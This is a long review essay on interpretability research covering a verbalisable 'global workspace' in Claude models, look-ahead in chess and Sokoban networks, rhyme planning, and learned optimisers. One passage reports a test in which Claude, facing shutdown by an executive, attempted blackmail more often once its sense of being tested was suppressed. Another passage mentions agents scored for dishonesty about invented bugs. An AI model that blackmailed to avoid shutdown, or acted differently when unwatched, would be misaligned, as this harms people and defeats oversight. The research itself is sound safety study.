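In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to explain why a mind might seem to have a central controller, though he denied that the brain contains a place where everything comes together for a central judge. He described the brain as parallel hardware that culture and habit, above all the habit of talking to oneself, have taught to behave at times like a serial machine, and he compared the result to a virtual machine. Someone who mutters "Where did I leave the keys?" may find that hearing the question brings up an answer that silent thought had not. Piccinini's objection that a virtual machine needs instructions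 in a digital memory counts against Dennett's comparison, but not against this loop of speaking and hearing. A language model has a literal version of the loop when it writes out its reasoning and reads it back.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed search for a workspace inside a language model. Anthropic conducted the search, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee also led the line-break study, which found that a model counts characters along a curve in its activations.

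Psychologists usually treat information as consciously accessible if a person can report it, so the researchers began by looking for activations that dispose the model to say particular words. Let hₖ be the residual stream at one position after layer k, and h_final the stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The researchers computed

Jₖ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₖ

over many positions in 1,000 stretches of ordinary text. The fraction is a table of slopes, called a Jacobian. Each entry gives how much one number in h_final changes when one number in hₖ rises slightly. The "Jacobian lens" multiplies an activation by this average table and then by W, the table with which the model converts its last vector into scores for words:

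lens(hₖ) = softmax(W norm(Jₖhₖ))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary.

Averaging distinguishes a direction that generally raises a word's score from one that happens to raise it in a particular text. Suppose adding a small amount of one direction changes the score for "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three texts, while adding a small amount of another changes it by 6, −4 and −2. The first direction has an average effect of 2 and the second has an average effect of 0, even though the second had the largest effect in any single text.

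Each token gets its own direction in this way, called a lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors overlap, and combining enough of them could produce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the activations formed by adding together a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive strengths. The J-space has no neurons of its own, since its directions use the same units as the rest of the activation.

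### Swapping one concept for another

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it in the middle layers. To see whether the model uses it, the researchers exchange the strengths of two lens vectors. If the activation contains "spider" at strength 3 and "ant" at strength 0.5, the new activation is

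h′ = h + (0.5 − 3)v_spider + (3 − 0.5)v_ant

and everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The model now answers 6.

On 50 two-step questions of this kind, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap led to the matching answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the two numbers directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number. If the animal swap worked only because the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6", both swaps should take effect at the same layers.

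The J-space also influences answers more than its size suggests. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for the unspoken concept by averaging activations from prompts that imply it, without using the lens. They then split the vector into a part inside the J-space, with 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped it from putting the concept back into the J-space in later layers.

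A workspace should make one item available for many purposes. When the researchers applied the same swap, from "France" to "China", in several prompts, the model gave China's capital, main language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens vectors for number words may miss the directions the model uses for them.

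Instructions can also bring a concept into the J-space. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". As it copied, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept less prominent than telling the model to think about it, but more prominent than not mentioning it.

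### Tasks that do not use the workspace

Most workspace theories also predict that routine processing can happen without the workspace. The researchers tested this with short Spanish passages that never name their language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
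| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar across eight passages. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in every task, but only some tasks depended on it. When the model continues a passage, it must get the language from elsewhere in the network.

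A character-counting experiment gave a variation on this result. When the model had to continue a text with lines of fixed width, the lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the count, the replacement changed its answer from F to S. The count was available to the model in all three cases, but the task determined whether it entered the J-space.

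For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position across a band of layers. They spared any word that the model was about to say, so that the damage would fall on reasoning and not on speech. Most predictions of ordinary text stayed the same. On a set of fourteen tasks, the results varied widely:

| Effect of removing the strongest lens vectors | Tasks |
|---|---|
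| Little or none, even across the widest band of layers | multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Performance well below that of the smaller, undamaged Haiku 4.5 | decoding a simple cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translation, writing sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues also used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The model's performance dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. They explain that the written steps hold intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to carry.

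It isn't obvious why trivia questions should need the J-space when exam questions do not, unless choosing a printed answer is easier than producing one. Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks "automatic", but concede that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that does not need it, but then the prediction about routine processing could never fail. The Spanish test is more convincing because it compares different uses of the same information in the same passage.

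### The middle layers and their capacity

The J-space works differently at different depths of the network. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever a model's actual depth. Before about layer 38 the lens gives mostly noise, and after about layer 92 it gives the next word the model will write. In between, it finds abstract content that often persists over several tokens. The boundary at 38 might exist only because the lens can't read earlier layers, so the researchers also tested for the boundary without the lens.

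They did this by feeding the model a word halfway between two others. In a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …", they replaced the vector for the country with a mixture of two,

(1 − α) × country B + α × country A

and raised α from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from B to A as the mixture changed. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other at some threshold. The test covered 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. The jump resembles ignition, but Gurnee and colleagues note that Janiak and others had already found sharp boundaries of this kind in middle layers. It may be how such layers treat many inputs, whether or not those inputs compete for a workspace.

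A median of about 25 lens vectors are active at once in the middle band, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. One word can activate several related vectors, so these don't amount to 25 separate thoughts. After the model had read only "shark", the J-space already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present in the middle layers combined at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. With a list of 80 related words, nearly all 80 were present after the first few, including many the model had not yet read, so it evidently represents the category through its members. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

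The weights seem to favour these directions. MLPs in the middle layers amplify a lens vector up to about ten times as strongly as a random direction, and some attention heads copy J-space content from one position to another. In one experiment, the researchers added the lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" to the user's message, told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and asked what it detected. The model named the concept in 54 per cent of trials. Switching off the top 1 per cent of the copying heads reduced this to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

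Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the whole architecture of global workspace theory. They have not shown that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules with their own functions. A forward pass also has no loops, although extra layers may serve some of the same functions. The lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, and it lists them without their relations, so a researcher who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" cannot tell from the list how they are connected. Nobody can interpret some of the readings, and nobody yet knows what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

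### Whether its contents direct behaviour

If the J-space has a role in control, changing its contents should change what the model does as well as what it says. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's assistant and read emails showing that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. The J-space contained words such as "leverage" but also "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed a group of lens vectors related to testing, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

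*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) is Anthropic's published collection of invited responses from outside researchers. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a simpler explanation of the blackmail result. Removing the vector for "test" makes the model less likely to write the word, and the absence of that word from its written reasoning could change its later choices. He still expects some effect beyond this.

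In a training experiment, the researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They then tested it without asking for reflection, on a set of cases in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score was 0.07, down from 0.25 before training. Removing 176 lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but made no difference in the original model. On another test of deception, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement. These results show that J-space content influences behaviour, at least where training has put it there.

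### What other researchers accept and doubt

Dehaene and Naccache call the work a landmark. They recognise five features of their theory in it: the model can report the contents, the capacity is limited, the directions have wide connections, one item serves many tasks, and routine processing happens elsewhere. Their early comments also led the researchers to run some of the experiments.

Their doubts are mainly about four differences. They thought ignition had not yet been fully demonstrated, though the mixed-country test answers part of this. Twenty-five active concepts would far exceed the three or four items a person can usually hold in mind, but they accept that the real number of distinct ideas is smaller. They had predicted dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, and the J-space has none. They also consider the lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference, because a brain stays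 active without input, whereas a transformer only reacts to text. Processing text through successive layers and producing one token after another may partly make up for this.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin and his colleagues Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims that "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for it. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. Butlin and colleagues see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest claim adds that specialised modules all receive the same broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues have not shown this.

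They also raise a problem with the evidence for broadcast. The lens selects directions that have large effects on the model's later words, so it would be unsurprising if those directions also had large effects inside the network. These effects might travel by many unrelated routes. The copying heads suggest a shared route, but the published scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space.

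Working from an advance draft of the paper, Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They needed only 25 texts to compute the average table. Swapping lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructing it to think about something worked moderately well. The middle layers formed two or three overlapping bands, less clearly separated than in Claude. Tests with translation and misspelled words worked, but those with rhyme and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks experimental error or a weaker model could explain the failures.

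In Qwen, swapping the final answer to two-step questions always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This result is the most awkward, because two-step questions provide much of the evidence that the J-space carries reasoning. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be close to "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, in which case the model could reach Paris without a separate step. He considers the core claims replicated and is convinced that models have some working memory for intermediate results, but he gives no firm opinion on whether it is a global workspace.

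### Passing on an answer or working it out

Removing a channel shows that information has to pass through it, but not which side of the channel does the computing. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) gives an example with two modules, one that stores who holds each object and another that stores where each person is. The system answers "Where is the football?" correctly, but fails when the connection between the modules is cut. The first module may send the holder's name, which the second uses to look up that person's location. He and Wu call this recombination. The message could also already contain the location, which the second module only repeats. They call this relaying. Cutting the connection would stop either process.

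In their test, the researchers run the system on one text but replace the first module's message with the one it sent for another text. They choose the texts so that each explanation predicts a different answer. In the original text, the football is with Jeff in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the other text, Bill has the football in the kitchen.

| What the second module does | Answer |
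|---|---|
| Ignores the message | room |
| Relays the other text's answer | kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | hospital |

To check the test, He and Wu built two small networks that could only relay and two that could only recombine. The test identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

They then applied it to AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million weights, about a four-thousandth as many as Nanda's Qwen model. AFGW has four modules that can exchange information only through a workspace. One reads facts about who holds what, another reads facts about where people are, and the other two have no memory. For each word of the answer, the modules go through four rounds. In each round, every module writes a message p, and all of them receive the mixture

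b = π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + π₃p₃ + π₄p₄

where the weights π come from a softmax that can also give weight to an empty message. Training rewarded only correct answers, so nothing told the modules what to send.

Four trained versions answered 98 per cent of the questions that needed both kinds of fact. Switching the workspace off cut accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points but hardly affected questions that needed only one kind. After He and Wu swapped the messages, the models gave the answer that recombination predicts in 97 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without the swap. The message works by changing what the second module looks up. When He and Wu kept the new message but restored the module's original memory queries, the original answer came back in all but one case.

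Models with a workspace did not always use it in this way. In one design, a single module could read every fact, and the trained model barely used its broadcast. Two other models differed only in their training data, yet one relayed and the other recombined. Both had the same accuracy and gave the same results when the workspace was switched off and in an ordinary patching test. Another design had a second route between the modules. Switching off its workspace did so little damage that the workspace seemed nearly unnecessary, but the exchange of messages showed that the model was using it.

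This weakens the fourteen-task experiment on Claude as evidence of a workspace, because removing lens vectors cannot show whether later layers combine the contents with other information or only pass them on. The swaps are better evidence. When swapping France for China works, the model no longer answers "Paris", so the new vector affects the answer. The same vector yields a capital, a language or a continent depending on the question, so later layers must be combining it with the question in those trials rather than passing on a finished answer. But the researchers constructed these vectors with the lens, whereas He and Wu moved messages that the model had produced. He and Wu's test has been informative mainly in small models with built-in boundaries between modules. They also applied it at one known point in an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but not to the J-space.

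### How far a workspace resembles an operating system

The J-space does not schedule work. Every attention head and MLP runs in every pass, in the same order, whatever the J-space contains. Hearsay-II needed a scheduler because its modules had to take turns on the processor. In Claude, the information that enters the J-space varies, as do the later components that respond to it. Nanda and his colleagues have preliminary evidence that some J-space contents might start a particular kind of processing. In Qwen, Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences, and pushing the activations away from those tokens made the model miss puns more often. The tokens could prompt later components to interpret the sentence, or they could only be a sign of confusion.

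Memory allocation is a slightly closer comparison. The J-space has limited room, and a change of subject clears out old contents. However, no component is known to assign places to new items or record which places are free. Clearing the J-space also loses less information than overwriting a computer's memory cell, because attention can still retrieve the displaced information from earlier positions in the text.

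An operating system and a workspace differ most in isolation. An operating system keeps programs out of one another's memory, while a workspace is useful because many processes can read the same contents. The swap did not affect the Spanish continuation, but this shows only that the continuation did not depend on the swapped vector, not that a barrier protected it. AFGW does have such barriers, which He and Wu built so that they could trace every message.

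Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space "privileged", meaning that its contents have unusually wide effects. In an operating system, privilege is the power to permit or forbid. In the closest test of such a power, researchers gave Claude a sentence that hinted at France without naming it and told Claude to name a different country. When they removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, Claude named France by mistake about five times as often, according to Dehaene and Naccache, though it could still name France when asked to. The J-space therefore helps to hold back an obvious answer but cannot forbid it. To guarantee that a language model cannot delete a file, developers still have to put that rule in the software around it.

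## Planning and search inside networks

According to the sixth claim, a system stores a goal and works towards it. The General Problem Solver did this by following an explicit procedure. A trained network could have learned such a procedure whether or not it stores its goal as a separate item, so the procedure needs its own tests.

### What counts as search

To a programmer, search means generating options, predicting what each would lead to, comparing the predicted outcomes and choosing the option with the best one. Suppose a robot in a maze reaches a junction. The left passage ends in a wall after two squares, and the right one leads to the exit after five. A search program simulates taking each passage, scores the wall 0 and the exit 1, and turns the robot right.

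A trained reflex could produce the same turn. If the wider passage nearly always led to the exit in the training mazes, a network might have learned to take the wider passage. A network can also represent the future without searching. It might contain a state that means "exit ahead" without having processed the left passage as an alternative. Researchers can test for search by leaving the junction as it was but changing what lies beyond it, so that the right passage ends in a wall and the left one leads to the exit. A network that searches then turns left, while one that relies on the reflex still turns right.

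A probe can read a future action from a network's activations even if the network does not plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that can only write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, but the model needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen say that a language model plans only if an internal state causes a particular later word and also shapes the words in between to lead up to it. For agents that play games, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) requires that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Only the second definition includes evaluation, so a model can plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense without searching.

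### A chess network without its search program

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has two parts. A conventional program searches through possible continuations, and a neural network guides the search by estimating which moves are worth exploring and who will win. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that processes each of the 64 squares the way a language model processes a token. One forward pass gives a probability for every legal move, and this alone is enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

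The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook's move.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered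 the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the attention weight linking those two squares to zero did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads attend along the legal moves of a particular piece, so a "rook head" connects h4 to the squares a rook there would attack. When the researchers stopped such heads from passing on the effects of the third move, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. A probe identified the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained copy of the network.

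Leela thus represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play. A sceptic can also argue that, because Leela was trained to reproduce the choices of a search program, it may have memorised "sacrifice the knight, then mate with the rook" as one pattern. A detector for that pattern would need information from h4 too, so the patching result does not exclude it. The experiment on piece heads is harder to explain this way, because it shows that the network uses information about what the rook could do after moving.

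Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth move and weaker traces of the seventh. Disrupting the squares of one line often led the network to choose the alternative, which Cruz takes as evidence that it handles more than one line. Search would produce this result, but so would two memorised patterns competing for the output. The head that carries information backwards mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. This suggests several specialised mechanisms more than a single general procedure.

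The clearest evidence against a full search comes from puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right solution appeared in a middle layer but not in the final output. Signs of look-ahead remained, with somewhat smaller effects. But late layers favoured safe moves, and 87.3 per cent of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe moves, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

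Sandmann and colleagues also gave the network the position after the right move and the position after the move it had preferred. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, it rated its chances higher after the right move, so a search that compared these ratings would have chosen that move. However, the network produced the ratings in separate passes, so they may not have been available when it chose. Look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on Leela's move, and a learned preference can outweigh it.

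A chess program usually stores a line of play as a list of moves and works through it in order. Leela's network instead ties each future move to the square where the piece lands. It processes all the squares together, while attention passes information between them from layer to layer. Researchers have not found a list of moves in the network.

### Routes across a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a grid of walls onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and others trained a type of network called a DRC on this game by rewarding it for solving levels. They gave it no search program and no explicit model of the rules. The network has a group of units for each square of the board, linked to the groups for neighbouring squares. It usually runs its three layers three times before every move and carries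 its activations over to the next move, so it has the loops that a transformer's forward pass lacks.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from each square's units whether the agent would push a box off that square and in which direction. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. To test whether the agent uses these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively.

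When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes shown by the arrows also increasingly matched what it later did. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes from selected examples. In some levels, the arrows first trace a blocked route and then switch to a longer, open one.

In 2024, Taufeeque and others found that such a network often pauses before acting and that its plan changes faster during the pauses. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained much of how the network builds its routes and found that researchers can read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of routes. High activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels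 had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

The weights between these channels show how a route develops:

1. Some weights detect boxes and targets and mark the first squares of possible routes beside them.
2. Others extend the marks across the board, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
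3. Walls contribute negative values. The same weights pass these back along a route and erase the part that leads to a dead end.
4. If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Suppose a corridor has a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, so the box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6. If the marks spread by one square per round, they develop as follows:

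| Round | Squares marked "push right" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5 and 6 |
| 2 | 1 to 6 |

A route of 12 pushes would take five rounds to join up. The agent tends to take the shorter route because it is joined up sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the strength of the marks reflects a route's length, although training deducted 0.1 points for every step. They used these findings to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

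Of the networks discussed here, this one comes closest to the programmer's definition. It generates several routes at once, and its weights encode where a push moves a box and which pushes a wall prevents. The routes then compete, and the one with the stronger marks at the box is selected. When the researchers removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Unlike a programmer's search, the network doesn't score finished outcomes and pick the highest score. Its plan is a pattern across the board that many units settle into together, rather than a list of steps, and separate channels extract only the next action.

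The agent's performance on an unfamiliar board suggests that it did more than memorise routes from its very large number of training levels. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. A general rule for extending routes would help on a board that size, unlike routes memorised from small boards. Bush and colleagues also found that their agent revised its routes when walls appeared or disappeared during a level.

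The result may depend a good deal on the network's design. Its units are laid out like the board, which makes rules about neighbouring squares easy to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network without loops and in a second game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Planning is harder to test for in language models, because text has no board on which to lay out a plan. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it in poems written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached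 the last word.

The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", taken from another poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a further test on 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70 per cent of cases, and the rest of the line changed to suit. For example, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

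This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and the two candidate words resemble the options a search would generate. But the experiments do not show that the model predicted how a line ending in each word would turn out, or that it compared the results. The model may have used "rabbit" only because the word goes with carrots. The plan also specifies only the last word of the line, not the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

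Studies from 2026 disagree about how common planning is in open models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning for rhymes and answers in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen found much less in the Qwen-3 family. They first tested sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The version with 14 billion weights usually chose correctly. Turning off its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying such features in models that had failed made "an" much more likely.

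Couplets gave a different result. Adding features for a new rhyme at the end of the first line made the larger models use that rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. To test whether the model had written the rest of the second line to suit the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and had the model fill it in again with the features still added. The model produced the new rhyme about as often from the line it had originally written as from the line it wrote with the added features. The model therefore had the rhyme available early but did little to prepare for it in the preceding words. In most of the couplets they traced, the model wrote with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only as the second neared its end.

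Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also found that models can contain information they don't use. A probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, and more easily in larger ones. But only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the line.

The most thorough negative result concerns small models. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third, so that the fourth line needed a different rhyme in each. Jacopin then replaced the whole state at the line break, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the state from the other poem. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 new lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The two states differed, so the line break carried some information about the preceding word,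 but the difference had no detectable effect on the rhyme. The replacement left that word unchanged, so the model could still have used it to choose the original rhyme.

In another test on the same model, Jacopin added a feature for a new rhyme word at the line break. In 703 of 720 cases, the word appeared as the first word of the next line, and the change did not redirect the rhyme at the end. The models in this study had at most 2.6 billion weights, so Jacopin treats the findings as a limit on the Claude result rather than a refutation.

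Jacopin also repeated the steering method from *What's the plan?*. The rate of rhyming fell from 60 to 30 per cent in a Llama model but rose by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. The method evidently affects whether a model rhymes, but these results do not show that the model has chosen a particular word in advance.

A sceptic could argue that in Claude, "grab it" calls up "rabbit" by association and the model then writes towards the most prominent word. The interventions rule out pure improvisation in the poems where they worked, but not this explanation. Researchers could test for search by making one candidate word harder to end the second line with, for instance by restricting that line's length or grammar, without weakening the word's association with the first line. If the model compares possible lines, the features for that word should weaken at the line break, before the model starts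 the second line.

None of these experiments examined a language model working as an agent, for example one that decides which file to edit. Such a model can write several options in its chain of thought and compare them there, which is a visible form of search. It is harder to establish whether the model also searches without writing anything down. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the right next word even after a model has prepared badly for it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes that help, so it may encourage more planning. They propose tracing an agent's decision back from a direction in its activations that represents an action, such as refusing a request, but few researchers have tried this.

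## Goals as stored objectives or learned tendencies

If a trained network has a stored goal like the target description in the General Problem Solver, some state inside it specifies an outcome, and the rest of the network works to bring it about. People also use the word "goal" for several other things, and they can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

### Four things called a goal

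Suppose a company trains a language model to repair software, and a user then asks it to fix a login page. "The model's goal" could mean any of these:

| Sense of "goal" | Example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | one point for every program that passes its tests | the training software |
| Represented objective | an internal state for "the tests pass", which the network uses to choose between possible repairs | the activations and weights |
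| Pattern in behaviour | choices that look like those of someone who prefers short programs | a record of what the model does |
| Instruction | "Fix the login page" | the prompt |

The training signal changes the weights but plays no part in ordinary use. GPT-4's training minimised its prediction error, but in an interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Quintin Pope denies that minimising this error is GPT-4's goal.

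An observer can summarise a pattern in a system's behaviour with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The function fits if the system reliably chooses outcomes with higher numbers. It may fit perfectly even if nothing inside the system corresponds to those numbers.

The instruction is the closest match to the General Problem Solver's target description, because a user can read and replace it. However, the instruction is text the network receives, and it has an effect only because training gave the weights a tendency to follow instructions. The sixth claim, applied to the network itself, is about a represented objective.

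### The engineer and the biologist

*How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?*, a 2016 Slate Star Codex essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, clearly sets out two opposite expectations about where an AI's motivation would come from. Alexander called the essay uninformed speculation. When he wrote it, neural networks were best known for recognising images and speech.

On the engineer's view, recognising things is one tool among many. A program that proves theorems is useful, but something else has to supply the goal of proving them and use the results. A machine with the goal of getting paperclips might use a neural network to recognise them, but the goal would come from a separate part that probably looks more like ordinary programming.

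In the biologist's view, the brain uses similar cells for perception and motivation, and both evolved in small steps from the same few hundred neurons in worms. Even the frontal lobe, which people associate with planning and the will, probably developed from areas that handled perception in fish. So a network that can perceive may need only slight changes to have motives, which would be a mixture of desires like a person's. An AI might want paperclips the way people can want sex, without subordinating everything else to it.

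Alexander also suggested how such a network might acquire a moral sense. Children learn what a bird is from a few examples, without a definition, and could learn "good" and "bad" the same way. A network that learned such categories could judge new cases without containing a definition that a researcher could find and edit. One objection is that the network might learn that happiness is good and conclude that everyone should be forced to take heroin. Alexander replied that humans do not draw this conclusion, but admitted that he did not know why.

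Developers have built language models in line with the biologist's view. They train one network for everything and do not attach a hand-written module for goals. But training could still produce a separate part for goals of the kind the engineer expected.

### Objectives that nobody wrote

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Whether a network is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure and cannot be settled by the results it achieves.

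Their argument that a trained network might have an unintended objective runs as follows:

1. Training adjusts a network's weights so that the network scores well on the training signal.
2. On some tasks, a network could score well by comparing possible actions against an objective of its own and choosing the best.
3. Training may therefore produce an optimiser even if no programmer asked for one.
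4. Nothing copies the training signal into the network. Training keeps whatever internal objective led to high scores.
5. Different objectives can produce the same behaviour in every situation that occurs during training.
6. So the network may skilfully pursue the wrong objective in a new situation.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns a point for reaching a door in a maze, where every training maze has red doors. The agent earns the same points in training whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with a blue door and a red object, an agent with the first objective goes to the door and one with the second goes to the object, though both navigate equally well.

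The second step needs the most support. Even the Sokoban agent, with its competing routes, does not seem to score finished plans against an objective. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. The fifth step does not depend on search, since habits can also work in the training mazes and fail elsewhere.

### Changing the target of a search

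If a network did contain an optimiser, researchers might be able to give it a better objective directly. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumes that networks form concepts that match human ones, such as "what the user intends", and that they contain a general search procedure that accepts different targets. Researchers would find the concept and the search procedure, then rewire the network to make the concept the search's target. People would still have to choose the right target, but the network would no longer be pursuing one it had acquired by accident.

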